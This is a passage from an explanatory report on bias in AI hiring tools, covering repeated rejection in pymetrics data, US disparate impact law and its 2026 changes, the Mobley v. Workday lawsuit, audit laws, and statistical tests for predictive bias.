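Impact ratios compare groups, so they cannot show whether the same people keep being rejected. Bommasani and colleagues call it *systemic rejection* when a person applies to several positions and the vendor's models recommend them for none. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and to 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people would fail everywhere through bad luck alone. To estimate how many, the researchers calculated what would happen if each position's decision were independent of the others. The chance that a person fails at all k positions is then the product of the positions' rejection rates:

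baseline = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Each s is one position's selection rate. If every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them, as would about 0.02% of people who applied to ten. The study's baseline is more precise because it uses the actual rate for each position people applied to. For every number of applications, the observed share of people rejected everywhere was higher than that baseline, by far more than chance would explain.

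Only 522 applicants sent exactly ten applications, so the 4% figure for that group represents about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because 35,712 people sent that many. Most applicants (84%) sent only one.

The vendor's design produced some of the overlap directly. Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one employer. Applicants were rarely scored by the same model twice, but those who were got the same score both times. More often, different models scored the same game results, because pymetrics kept each person's results for 330 days and reused them. If two models gave similar weight to the same features, a person who failed one would probably fail the other. Someone who played badly because of a distraction could be scored on those results at one employer after another for most of a year.

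Repeated rejection is not necessarily a fault, though. If many jobs need the same ability and the models measure it well, applicants who lack it will be rejected repeatedly. The study had no data on job performance or any other measure of applicant quality, so it cannot distinguish accurate rejections from a mistake the models share.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used Kline and colleagues' experiment on Fortune 500 companies, most of which probably did not share a vendor. They treated résumés with the same name and other key details as one applicant. The share of these applicants whom every employer ignored closely matched the baseline. They take this as a sign that the excess at pymetrics may come from relying on a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that could lead even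 unconnected employers to reject the same people.

A simulation tested whether applying more widely would help. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 people, all of whom passed at least 52 models. The researchers then limited each person to more plausible choices, the models that had also screened people who applied to the same positions. Under this limit, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing a model would only have put them in the pool that recruiters consider.

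The same problem could arise if many employers use the same few language models to read the same résumés. The pymetrics records cannot show how often that happens, because they end in 2022 and cover only one vendor's games.

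## Disparate impact as a legal claim

The pymetrics records show adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions, but this does not prove that any employer broke the law. In the United States, a rejected applicant can claim *disparate treatment*, meaning that someone treated the applicant differently because of group membership. The applicant can also claim *disparate impact*, meaning that a neutral practice causes an unjustified adverse impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects people with disabilities.

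### Intent and consequences

Disparate treatment usually requires intent. An employer that told a chatbot to reject women would be an easy case. A paired-résumé test is weaker evidence of intent, since a model can score two names differently without anyone at the employer or vendor wanting it to. In an early ruling in 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the best-known US lawsuit over AI hiring. The applicant had not alleged that Workday, the vendor, meant employers to use its tools to discriminate.

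Title VII also protects majority groups. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that placed an extra burden on majority-group plaintiffs in disparate treatment cases. White or male applicants could therefore sue over the kind of preference that many newer language models show for Black and female candidates, though they would face the same difficulty proving intent.

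An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing these claims, traces them to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

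A model that is not given an applicant's race is neutral in the same sense as Duke Power's test, so deleting the race column does not protect an employer from a disparate impact claim.

### The three steps of a claim

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the impact. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon company pointed out that its cannery workers were mostly not White, while its other workers were mostly White. The Supreme Court held that this comparison was not enough, because the difference could have many innocent causes. The workers had to identify the hiring practice responsible.

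For an AI tool, this means separating the model's effect from the effects of the employer's fixed filters and the recruiters' later decisions. The invented tool's selection rates would be good evidence if the applicants' lawyers could obtain them and show that employers acted on the tool's recommendations.

The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and therefore needs a business justification. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court had required workers to prove that the employer lacked such a justification, but the 1991 Act moved the burden of proof to the employer.

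The employer using the hypothetical tool would have a reasonable defense. About 74% of the people the tool recommends would earn a strong rating, compared with 15% of those it turns down. A real employer knows only how the people it hired performed, so it would have to argue from incomplete records.

Even if the defense succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. For a model, that alternative might be a different set of features. This is practical, since Pymetrics already searched for such sets, but an outsider would find it hard to do the same without access to the model and its training data.

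A gap in selection rates like those at pymetrics can thus open a case without deciding it.

### How much justification an employer needs

Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity". The Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule, treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has *validated* it, meaning the employer has evidence linking the procedure to the job. The guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that compares scores with job performance.

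The Office of Legal Counsel considers this far too demanding. In its view, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Requirements such as aptitude tests and SAT scores would be presumed to be job-related, and only arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the work could create liability.

These readings could lead to different results for the same AI tool. Suppose a model scores applicants by how closely they resemble current employees. Under the guidelines, an employer whose model had adverse impact would need evidence that the resemblance mattered for the job. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, a plausible explanation might be enough, even if the scores did not predict job performance.

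The Office of Legal Counsel bases its position mainly on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It argues that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the department lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

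The Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to treat disparate impact as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court ruled for the workers even though it accepted that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. The office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intent, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to require a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court has not yet applied that reasoning to Title VII.

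The dispute matters for attempts to remove bias from models. The office states that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a vendor might break the law by rejecting a model because of its impact ratio and choosing another. Yet under the third step of a disparate impact claim, employers are expected to adopt alternatives with less impact. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court distinguished throwing out test results from considering how to design a fair test before anyone takes it. Choosing a model before using it on applicants seems closer to designing a fair test. The 1991 Act, however, explicitly forbids adjusting applicants' scores by group.

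### What the federal government has withdrawn

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum ...", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact claims, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026).

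The Justice Department quoted the objection that disparate impact liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ. Under the three steps, a gap in outcomes does not create such a presumption by itself, because the applicant must connect it to a practice and the employer can then justify that practice. The objection is stronger if it is about the cost of proving a justification under the guidelines.

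The head of the EEOC, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel in February 2026 whether the agency's approach was constitutional. The office answered on June 9 that it was not. Its opinion covers the Uniform Guidelines and a 1979 set of guidelines on affirmative action. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the opinion binds only the EEOC.

The EEOC has since acted on both documents and on its separate guidance about criminal records. It rescinded the affirmative action guidelines on June 29, so employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). In October, it voted to rescind the criminal records guidance, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

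Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines took longer. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed withdrawal went to the White House for review in October 2026. The EEOC then approved the final rule mentioned earlier. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal government, had already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expected little practical effect on private employers.

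The position in early December 2026 was as follows:

| Law or document | Federal action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, as amended in 1991 | None by Congress | Still allows disparate impact claims |
| Uniform Guidelines (1978) | EEOC approved a final rule withdrawing them | EEOC had projected an effective date in January 2027 |
| Affirmative action guidelines (1979) | EEOC rescinded them | Final, effective July 6, 2026 |
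| Guidance on criminal records (2012) | EEOC voted to rescind it | Final |
| OPM's references to the Uniform Guidelines | OPM removed them | Interim final rule, effective July 31, 2026 |

Withdrawing guidelines does not repeal Title VII. The EEOC acknowledges in its 2026 regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under Title VII only about procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that applicants can still sue under Title VII and state laws. But applicants who sue without the EEOC's help will usually have to obtain the selection data themselves.

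The Office of Legal Counsel explicitly set aside age discrimination. The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the ADEA in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but employers can defend themselves by showing they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Office's exception for age is important in the Workday case, where the largest group to join so far is suing over age.

### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as agent

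In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and process job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and his résumé lists a degree from Morehouse College. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He also alleges that Workday's tools rely on biased training data and incorporate pymetrics' technology.

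Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to revise it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July 2024, she let the disparate impact claims proceed. Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA all define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Workday had argued that discrimination law did not apply to it as a software vendor, but Lin held that it could be an agent if employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews. The EEOC had argued for the same theory in a brief, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*. Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

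At this stage, the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She had no selection rates for any group, and relied on the number and timing of his rejections and the alleged bias in the training data. A rejection at night suggests that software was involved, but that software could have been a simple filter set by the employer. The ruling therefore established that a vendor can be liable as an agent, but did not find that Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone.

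### The age collective and the 2026 rulings

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a *collective action*, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who say Workday's AI tools scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the test for approval a "low bar". Lin found it enough that Mobley had alleged a common policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system. In July 2025, she ruled that the collective included applicants processed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. More than 15,000 people have joined.

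A much larger figure often cited in the case is the roughly 1.1 billion applications rejected through Workday's software, according to court filings reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Employers can use the software without turning on its AI features, so the figure does not show how many people a model rejected.

Workday says it rigorously tests its products, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order it to hand over its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had curated the data, and the judge held that attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The plaintiffs therefore cannot use the results, and the public cannot check the company's statement against them.

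On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that, under that law, Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct even if its customers are not. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, without deciding whether it had merit, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it.

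She also allowed Jill Hughes's disability claim, which concerns asthma and surviving cancer, according to HR Dive. The complaint alleges that hiring tools can infer poor health from proxies such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Workday called the lawsuit's claims false and said that its technology considers only job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even if the tools don't use disability directly, they could still disadvantage applicants with disabilities by treating gaps in employment as relevant to their qualifications.

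### Workday's attempt to break up the case

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two motions that Workday filed on November 10, 2026. One asks Judge Lin to break up the age collective. The other opposes the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says could include millions of applicants.

Workday argues that the case does not concern one common practice. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a position; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built the features using different training data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on. It also argues that there is no evidence that these features processed the applications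 of most people in the collective.

If that is true, it is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, since an applicant whom a model never scored cannot have lost a job because of its score. Lin's earlier ruling does not settle the point, because once the parties have exchanged evidence, courts take "a more exacting look" at whether members of a collective have enough in common (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

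Bot Mutiny also reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Without some estimate of age, such as one based on graduation dates, nobody can compare selection rates for older and younger applicants. The plaintiffs therefore lack a key statistic, but the missing data is not evidence that the tools treated older applicants fairly.

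Workday also argues, less persuasively, that plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Most applications end that way whether or not a model is involved, and the plaintiffs are people who believe employers wrongly rejected them. A useful comparison would need the selection rates of all applicants at both sets of employers.

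Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but many might find that too expensive. No court has yet found that Workday's tools caused an unlawful disparate impact.

### Audit laws, state laws and the EU

Some governments impose duties on employers that apply before anyone sues. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit every year and notify candidates before using automated hiring tools. The law doesn't require a tool to achieve any particular impact ratio. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

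The city has rarely made those penalties a serious threat. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that in December 2025 New York's state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" during the law's first two years. Officials had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

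Since October 1, Connecticut's 2026 law has barred employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used automated technology. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence that an employer tested for bias, but testing does not guarantee protection. Employers must begin telling applicants about the tools in October 2027.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but a new law, SB 26-189, replaced it in May 2026. Descriptions of the 2024 act are therefore an unreliable guide to employers' current duties.

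The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must examine training data for possible biases, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

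## Statistical bias and predictive bias

Courts and regulators usually start by comparing how often a tool recommends members of each group. Statisticians and industrial psychologists, who study work and hiring, more often use "bias" to mean systematic error, where scores or estimates are too high or too low on average. In that sense, a tool can be unbiased despite a large gap in selection rates, or biased even when the rates are equal.

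### Bias and variance

Let θ be a true value, such as an applicant's chance of earning a strong rating, and let θ̂ be a model's estimate of it. If a developer trained the model many times on different samples of records, the estimates would vary around an average, E[θ̂]. Then:

statistical bias = E[θ̂] − θ

variance = E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²]

The average squared error of the estimates equals the bias squared plus the variance.

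Suppose the true chance is 0.40. One type of model, trained on five samples, gives estimates of 0.28, 0.52, 0.39, 0.46 and 0.35. They average 0.40, so the bias is zero, but the variance is 0.007. A simpler model gives 0.44, 0.46, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. Its bias is 0.05 and it has almost no variance, so its average squared error is about 0.0025, compared with 0.007 for the unbiased model. Developers often accept some statistical bias for this reason, for example when they penalize large weights.

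Hickman and colleagues describe statistical bias as error caused by an algorithm's mistaken assumptions, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. It need not involve groups or prejudice. A model that overestimates everyone's chances by 0.05 is statistically biased but treats no group worse than another.

A model can also have no bias overall and still be wrong about every group. In the invented example, 420 of the 1,000 applicants would earn a strong rating. A model that scored everyone 0.42 would be right on average, but it would underestimate group A, where the true share is 0.50, and overestimate group B, where it is 0.30.

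A model can predict each group's average correctly and still exaggerate the difference between groups, because model scores are often less spread out than the outcomes they predict. If two groups' ratings average 3.4 and 3.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap is 0.4 standard deviations. A model that reproduces both averages but halves the spread doubles the gap to 0.8 standard deviations, and a cut-off between the averages will then separate the groups more sharply than it would using the actual ratings.

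### Measurement bias

Industrial psychologists reserve "bias" for systematic errors that differ between groups. A test or rating has *measurement bias* if it scores one group too high or too low on the quality it is supposed to measure. *Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*, given to the EEOC, includes the example of a leadership test whose questions about leading a sports team might put women at a disadvantage.

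The error can come from including irrelevant information or leaving out relevant information. If a job only requires good answers, a program that scores interviews by facial expression includes irrelevant information. If the program ignores the applicant's words, it leaves out what the interview was meant to assess. Hickman and colleagues also cite evidence that automatic transcription is less accurate for Black speakers than for White speakers, and for people with accents. A program that scores the transcripts can therefore mark down a good answer because the software transcribed it incorrectly.

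Psychologists can look for measurement bias by having experts review each question, or by comparing people from different groups who have the same estimated ability. *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2024) cites a study of the second kind on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admissions test. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same estimated ability. Experts would find it much harder to review every feature in an AI tool that uses hundreds of them.

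### Predictive bias and Cleary's test

A test has *predictive bias* if it systematically over-predicts or under-predicts one group's later performance. It over-predicts if the group's members go on to perform worse than their scores imply, and under-predicts if they perform better.

The standard check comes from a 1968 study by Cleary, who compared how well admissions tests predicted the grades of Black and White students at three colleges. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, in *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (2010), set out the procedure for hiring. It uses employees' test scores (X), their job performance (Y) and their group (G, which is 0 for group A and 1 for group B), and fits three equations:

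1. Y = b₀ + b₁X + e
2. Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + e
3. Y = b₀ + b₁X + b₂G + b₃XG + e

Here, e is the part of performance that the equation does not predict. Equation 1 uses the same line for everyone. If equation 3 predicts performance significantly better than equation 1, the test has predictive bias. Comparing equations 2 and 3 shows whether the groups' lines have different slopes (b₃), and comparing equations 1 and 2 shows whether they have different intercepts (b₂).

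Suppose performance ratings follow these lines:

group A: Y = 2.0 + 0.02X

group B: Y = 1.8 + 0.02X

The lines for groups A and B have the same slope, but at any given score group B's average rating is 0.2 lower than group A's. If the groups are equal in size and have the same distribution of scores, the common line is Y = 1.9 + 0.02X, which over-predicts group B's average rating by 0.1 and under-predicts group A's by 0.1.

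*Understanding the Impact of Test Validity and Bias on Selection Errors* (Aguinis and Smith, 2007) works out what happens when an employer uses such a test without knowing it is biased. An employer that wants a rating of at least 3.2 would use the common line to set the cut-off at 65. Group A's own line reaches 3.2 at a score of 60, and group B's at 70. The employer therefore rejects people in group A who score from 60 to 65, although they are expected to meet the standard, and accepts people in group B who score from 65 to 70, although they are expected to fall short. Setting a separate cut-off for each group would prevent these errors, but US law does not allow it.

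When the slopes differ, the direction of the error can depend on the score. If group B's line were Y = 2.6 + 0.01X, the lines would cross at 60. People who scored 40 would average 3.0 in group B and 2.8 in group A, while people who scored 80 would average 3.4 in group B and 3.6 in group A. Hickman and colleagues mention, as an example of differing slopes, that commitment to an employer may predict quitting less well among women than among men.

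### Why the profession does not equate unequal outcomes with bias

The *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), is the main set of professional standards for hiring tests in the United States. The American Psychological Association has also approved it as an official statement. The Principles state that a difference in outcomes between groups does not by itself indicate bias. Groups of applicants may differ in the qualifications a job requires, and an accurate test will then reflect that difference.

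However, the Principles call for closer scrutiny when outcomes differ, because measurement or predictive bias could have caused the gap. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.76 should therefore investigate. Hickman and colleagues note that the word "bias" has a different meaning in New York City's required "bias audit," which reports group differences in scores or selection rates and does not test for either kind of error.

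Test publishers don't always do the checking that professional standards ask for. Aguinis and Culpepper cite a review of how often publishers of 18 intelligence and achievement tests followed 17 fairness practices from a related set of general testing standards. The publishers followed only four of the practices frequently and followed nine rarely.

### The same words in computer science

Hickman and colleagues reviewed 328 articles, mostly from computer science, and found that researchers there often call any difference in group averages "bias". Some of their other terms correspond to older ideas in psychology and law:

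| Computer science term | Meaning | Closest term in psychology or law |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal selection rates | No adverse impact |
| Fairness through unawareness | The model does not use group membership | No disparate treatment, at least in the model's inputs |
| Equal accuracy | Scores are equally accurate for each group | No measurement bias |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups whose features relate differently to the outcome | Slope differences in Cleary's test |
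| Historical bias | The model accurately reflects an unequal world | None |

The last two matches follow from the review's definitions but are not stated there directly. The vocabularies differ most on historical bias. If one group had worse schools and its members have fewer job skills as a result, a test that measures those skills accurately has historical bias but no measurement bias. An engineer and a psychologist could agree on all the facts about this test and still disagree about whether to call it biased.

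Hickman and colleagues found little attention to predictive bias in the computer science literature. They suggest that equal accuracy across groups is equivalent to the absence of predictive bias when the model's label is the outcome the employer cares about. This is true for some measures of accuracy but not for the most common ones, as the invented tool shows.

### Over-predicting the group that the tool recommends less often

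The tool recommends 80% of the strong applicants in each group and 20% of the others, so by the most common measures it is equally accurate for both. But its recommendations do not predict the same performance:

| | Group A rated strong | Group B rated strong | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 240 of 300 (80%) | 96 of 152 (63%) | 74% |
| Not recommended | 60 of 300 (20%) | 24 of 248 (10%) | 15% |

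An employer that ignored group membership would expect 74% of the recommended applicants to be strong. Only 63% of the recommended applicants in group B are strong, so the tool over-predicts group B. Cleary's test gives the same result if X is 1 for a recommendation and 0 otherwise. Group B's intercept is about 0.10 lower than group A's, which would rarely happen by chance in groups of this size. Its slope is about 0.07 lower, which could easily be due to chance.

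The tool over-predicts for group B because a smaller share of that group would be rated strong (30%, compared with 50% in group A). The tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but group B has proportionally more weak applicants whom it can recommend by mistake, so mistakes make up a larger share of the group's recommendations.

The same tool fails the four-fifths rule, so someone who defines bias by selection rates would call it biased against group B, while an industrial psychologist using Cleary's test would call it biased in that group's favor.

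### When the ratings are wrong

Cleary's test assumes that the measure of performance is sound. Suppose managers wrongly rated 80 of group B's strong workers as weak, and the tool recommends these 80 people at the same 20% rate as others with weak ratings. Group B then has 200 strong workers instead of 120, and the tool recommends 112 of them, the original 96 plus 16 of those the managers misjudged:

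| | Group A | Group B, according to the ratings | Group B, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong workers | 300 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
| Share of strong workers recommended | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| Share of recommended applicants who are strong | 80% | 63% | 74% |
| Share of rejected applicants who are strong | 20% | 10% | 35% |

Half of each group is now strong, so the difference in ratings comes entirely from the managers. The tool misses 44% of group B's strong workers and 20% of group A's. It still slightly over-predicts for the people it recommends from group B, but the people it rejects from that group are much better than their results suggest.

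An employer cannot determine whether its managers were right or wrong by analyzing their recorded ratings and recommendations alone, because the records would be the same in either case. The employer would need another measure of performance that did not depend on the same managers' opinions, such as sales figures or work samples graded without names.

The 56% figure depends on how the tool is assumed to treat the misjudged workers. If it detected some sign of their ability and recommended 40 of the 80, it would find 68% of group B's strong workers, still less than the 80% it finds in group A. A tool trained on the managers' ratings would be unlikely to learn such signs.

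Managers' errors can also favor a group. Aguinis and Culpepper discuss the possibility that some instructors give minority students higher grades than their work deserves while others are biased against them. If managers are too generous to a group, Cleary's test can miss real over-prediction. If a group's test scores and ratings are both too low, the errors can cancel out and the test can appear unbiased.

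Aguinis and colleagues use a reliability of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings, which means that only about half of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between workers. If the rest is random error that affects everyone equally, the ratings are imprecise but don't put either group at a disadvantage.

### The older consensus on tests

For about 40 years, most industrial psychologists agreed that predictive bias in ability tests was small and did not harm minorities. Studies rarely found different slopes for White and Black test takers. When they found different intercepts, the tests usually over-predicted Black people's performance. An earlier edition of SIOP's Principles described this as the usual pattern for Hispanic people as well.

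Aguinis and colleagues challenged this view with a simulation of almost 16 billion samples. They concluded that the standard procedure often misses real slope differences and can show over-prediction of minority performance where none exists. One reason is that studies of hiring tests are small. The median sample in a review of studies published between 1964 and 1992 was 103 people.

They argued that even large studies could miss slope differences. Their example was Rotundo and Sackett's study of a US government aptitude test, which had found none. They calculated that one comparison, of 17,020 White and 1,212 Black workers, had only a 10% chance of detecting the difference. In another, with 6,296 Black workers, the chance was 5%.

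The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Aguinis and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the data, where the test's correlation with performance was 0.15 for White workers and 0.14 for Black workers. Adjusted for the spread of scores and ratings, those correlations imply slopes of about 0.158 and 0.161. Because these slopes are nearly equal, the calculation does not show that the study would have missed a large difference.

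Their point about intercepts is stronger. Test scores contain random error, and when one group has a lower average ability, that error alone can make the group's intercept lower. If ability affects performance in the same way in both groups and the test is equally reliable for both, the equations in Aguinis and Culpepper's article give:

difference in intercepts = β(1 − r)(μ_B − μ_A)

Here β is the effect of ability on performance, r is the test's reliability and μ is each group's average ability. If β is 0.5, r is 0.8 and group B's average is one standard deviation lower, the intercept difference is −0.10. If the test were perfectly reliable, the difference would be zero. Aguinis and Culpepper cite a study of college admissions in which nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences stopped being significant after researchers accounted for measurement error in the test.

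An employer still has to use the imperfect score. A high score is more likely to include some luck when it comes from someone in a group with a lower average, so the employer would in fact over-predict that group's performance. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that ability matters less in the group's work.

### The dispute over college admissions and Hispanic applicants

Aguinis and Culpepper then compared the three equations on data from 176 US colleges, using a combination of high school grades and SAT scores to predict first-year grades. One comparison covered 29,734 Black and 304,372 White students, and the other 35,681 Latino and 308,818 White students. They judged the equations by the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each additional coefficient. The equation with different slopes and intercepts scored best in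 all 247 Black–White samples and all 264 Latino–White samples.

This is good evidence that a single line does not describe every group equally well. But the criterion only ranks the equations and does not show how large the bias is or which group it favors, so the result does not refute the older finding that tests over-predict Black students' grades. Mattern and Patterson, who first analyzed these data as employees of the College Board, which owns the SAT, had reported this over-prediction.

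Dahlke and Sackett, in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021), defended the older view, arguing that the familiar patterns by race and ethnicity hold across samples. The College Board paid for their research and supplied the data, and Sackett had worked for it as a consultant. They also used a measure of the size of the bias, which Hickman and colleagues give in a simplified form:

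predictive bias ≈ d_Y − r × d_X

In this formula, d_Y is the gap between two groups' average performance and d_X is the gap between their average test scores, both in standard deviations. r is the test's correlation with performance in the higher-scoring group. The test predicts a performance gap of r × d_X. It over-predicts the lower-scoring group's performance if the actual gap is larger than this, and under-predicts it if the gap is smaller.

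Small changes in the inputs can reverse the direction of predictive bias, which helps explain a continuing dispute about Hispanic job applicants. Aguinis and Culpepper report that Berry and colleagues concluded in 2020 that ability tests often under-predict Hispanic workers' performance, while Sackett, Zhang and Berry found over-prediction in 2023. The earlier study put the gap in test scores at 0.83 and the later one at 0.76. If, for illustration, test scores and performance have a correlation of 0.30, the predicted performance gaps are about 0.25 and 0.23. An actual gap of 0.24 would then count as under-prediction using the 2020 figure and over-prediction using the 2023 figure.

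Part of the disagreement is about how to correct for selective labels, since hired workers usually differ less from one another than applicants do. Sackett, Zhang and Berry did not correct the gap in test scores, because most of their studies tested people who already held the job and they saw no sign that hiring had narrowed the gap. Oh and colleagues replied that some narrowing was almost certain unless employers had hired at random.

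Over-prediction of Black test takers' performance remains the most common finding, although its size is uncertain and imperfect tests account for part of it. Research has not settled whether tests over-predict or under-predict the performance of Hispanic applicants. Aguinis and Culpepper object to treating over-prediction as harmless, because an unfair advantage for one group disadvantages another.

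### Little evidence on AI tools

Nearly all of this evidence concerns conventional ability tests and college admissions. Tippins told the EEOC that researchers had done little work on checking complex algorithms for predictive bias, and that the courts had hardly considered the methods. Hickman and colleagues found that studies of ways to reduce bias in hiring algorithms had not yet examined predictive bias in work outcomes.

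Cleary's test needs only the scores, group membership and later job performance of the people hired, so an employer could apply it to any tool that gives a score, including a language model, without access to the tool's internal workings. Few employers hire enough people for one job to get a clear answer, and those that combine data from different jobs may mistake differences between the jobs for differences between the groups.

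## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met

Computer scientists often turn a complaint about bias into a *fairness criterion*, a formal condition on a tool's selections or errors across groups. A developer can test a model against the criterion or train the model to meet it. When one group has a larger share of strong applicants than another, a tool that meets one criterion usually fails another, even though the complaints behind them sound compatible.

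### Five criteria

In the table below, R is 1 if the tool recommends an applicant, Y is 1 if a manager would rate the applicant strong, S is the tool's score and G is the applicant's group. P stands for a share, so "P(R = 1 given G)" is the share of a group whom the tool recommends. The last two columns give the results for the invented tool that screened 1,000 applicants:

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Complaint it answers | Group A | Group B |
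|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(R = 1 given G) | The tool recommends fewer of us | 50% | 38% |
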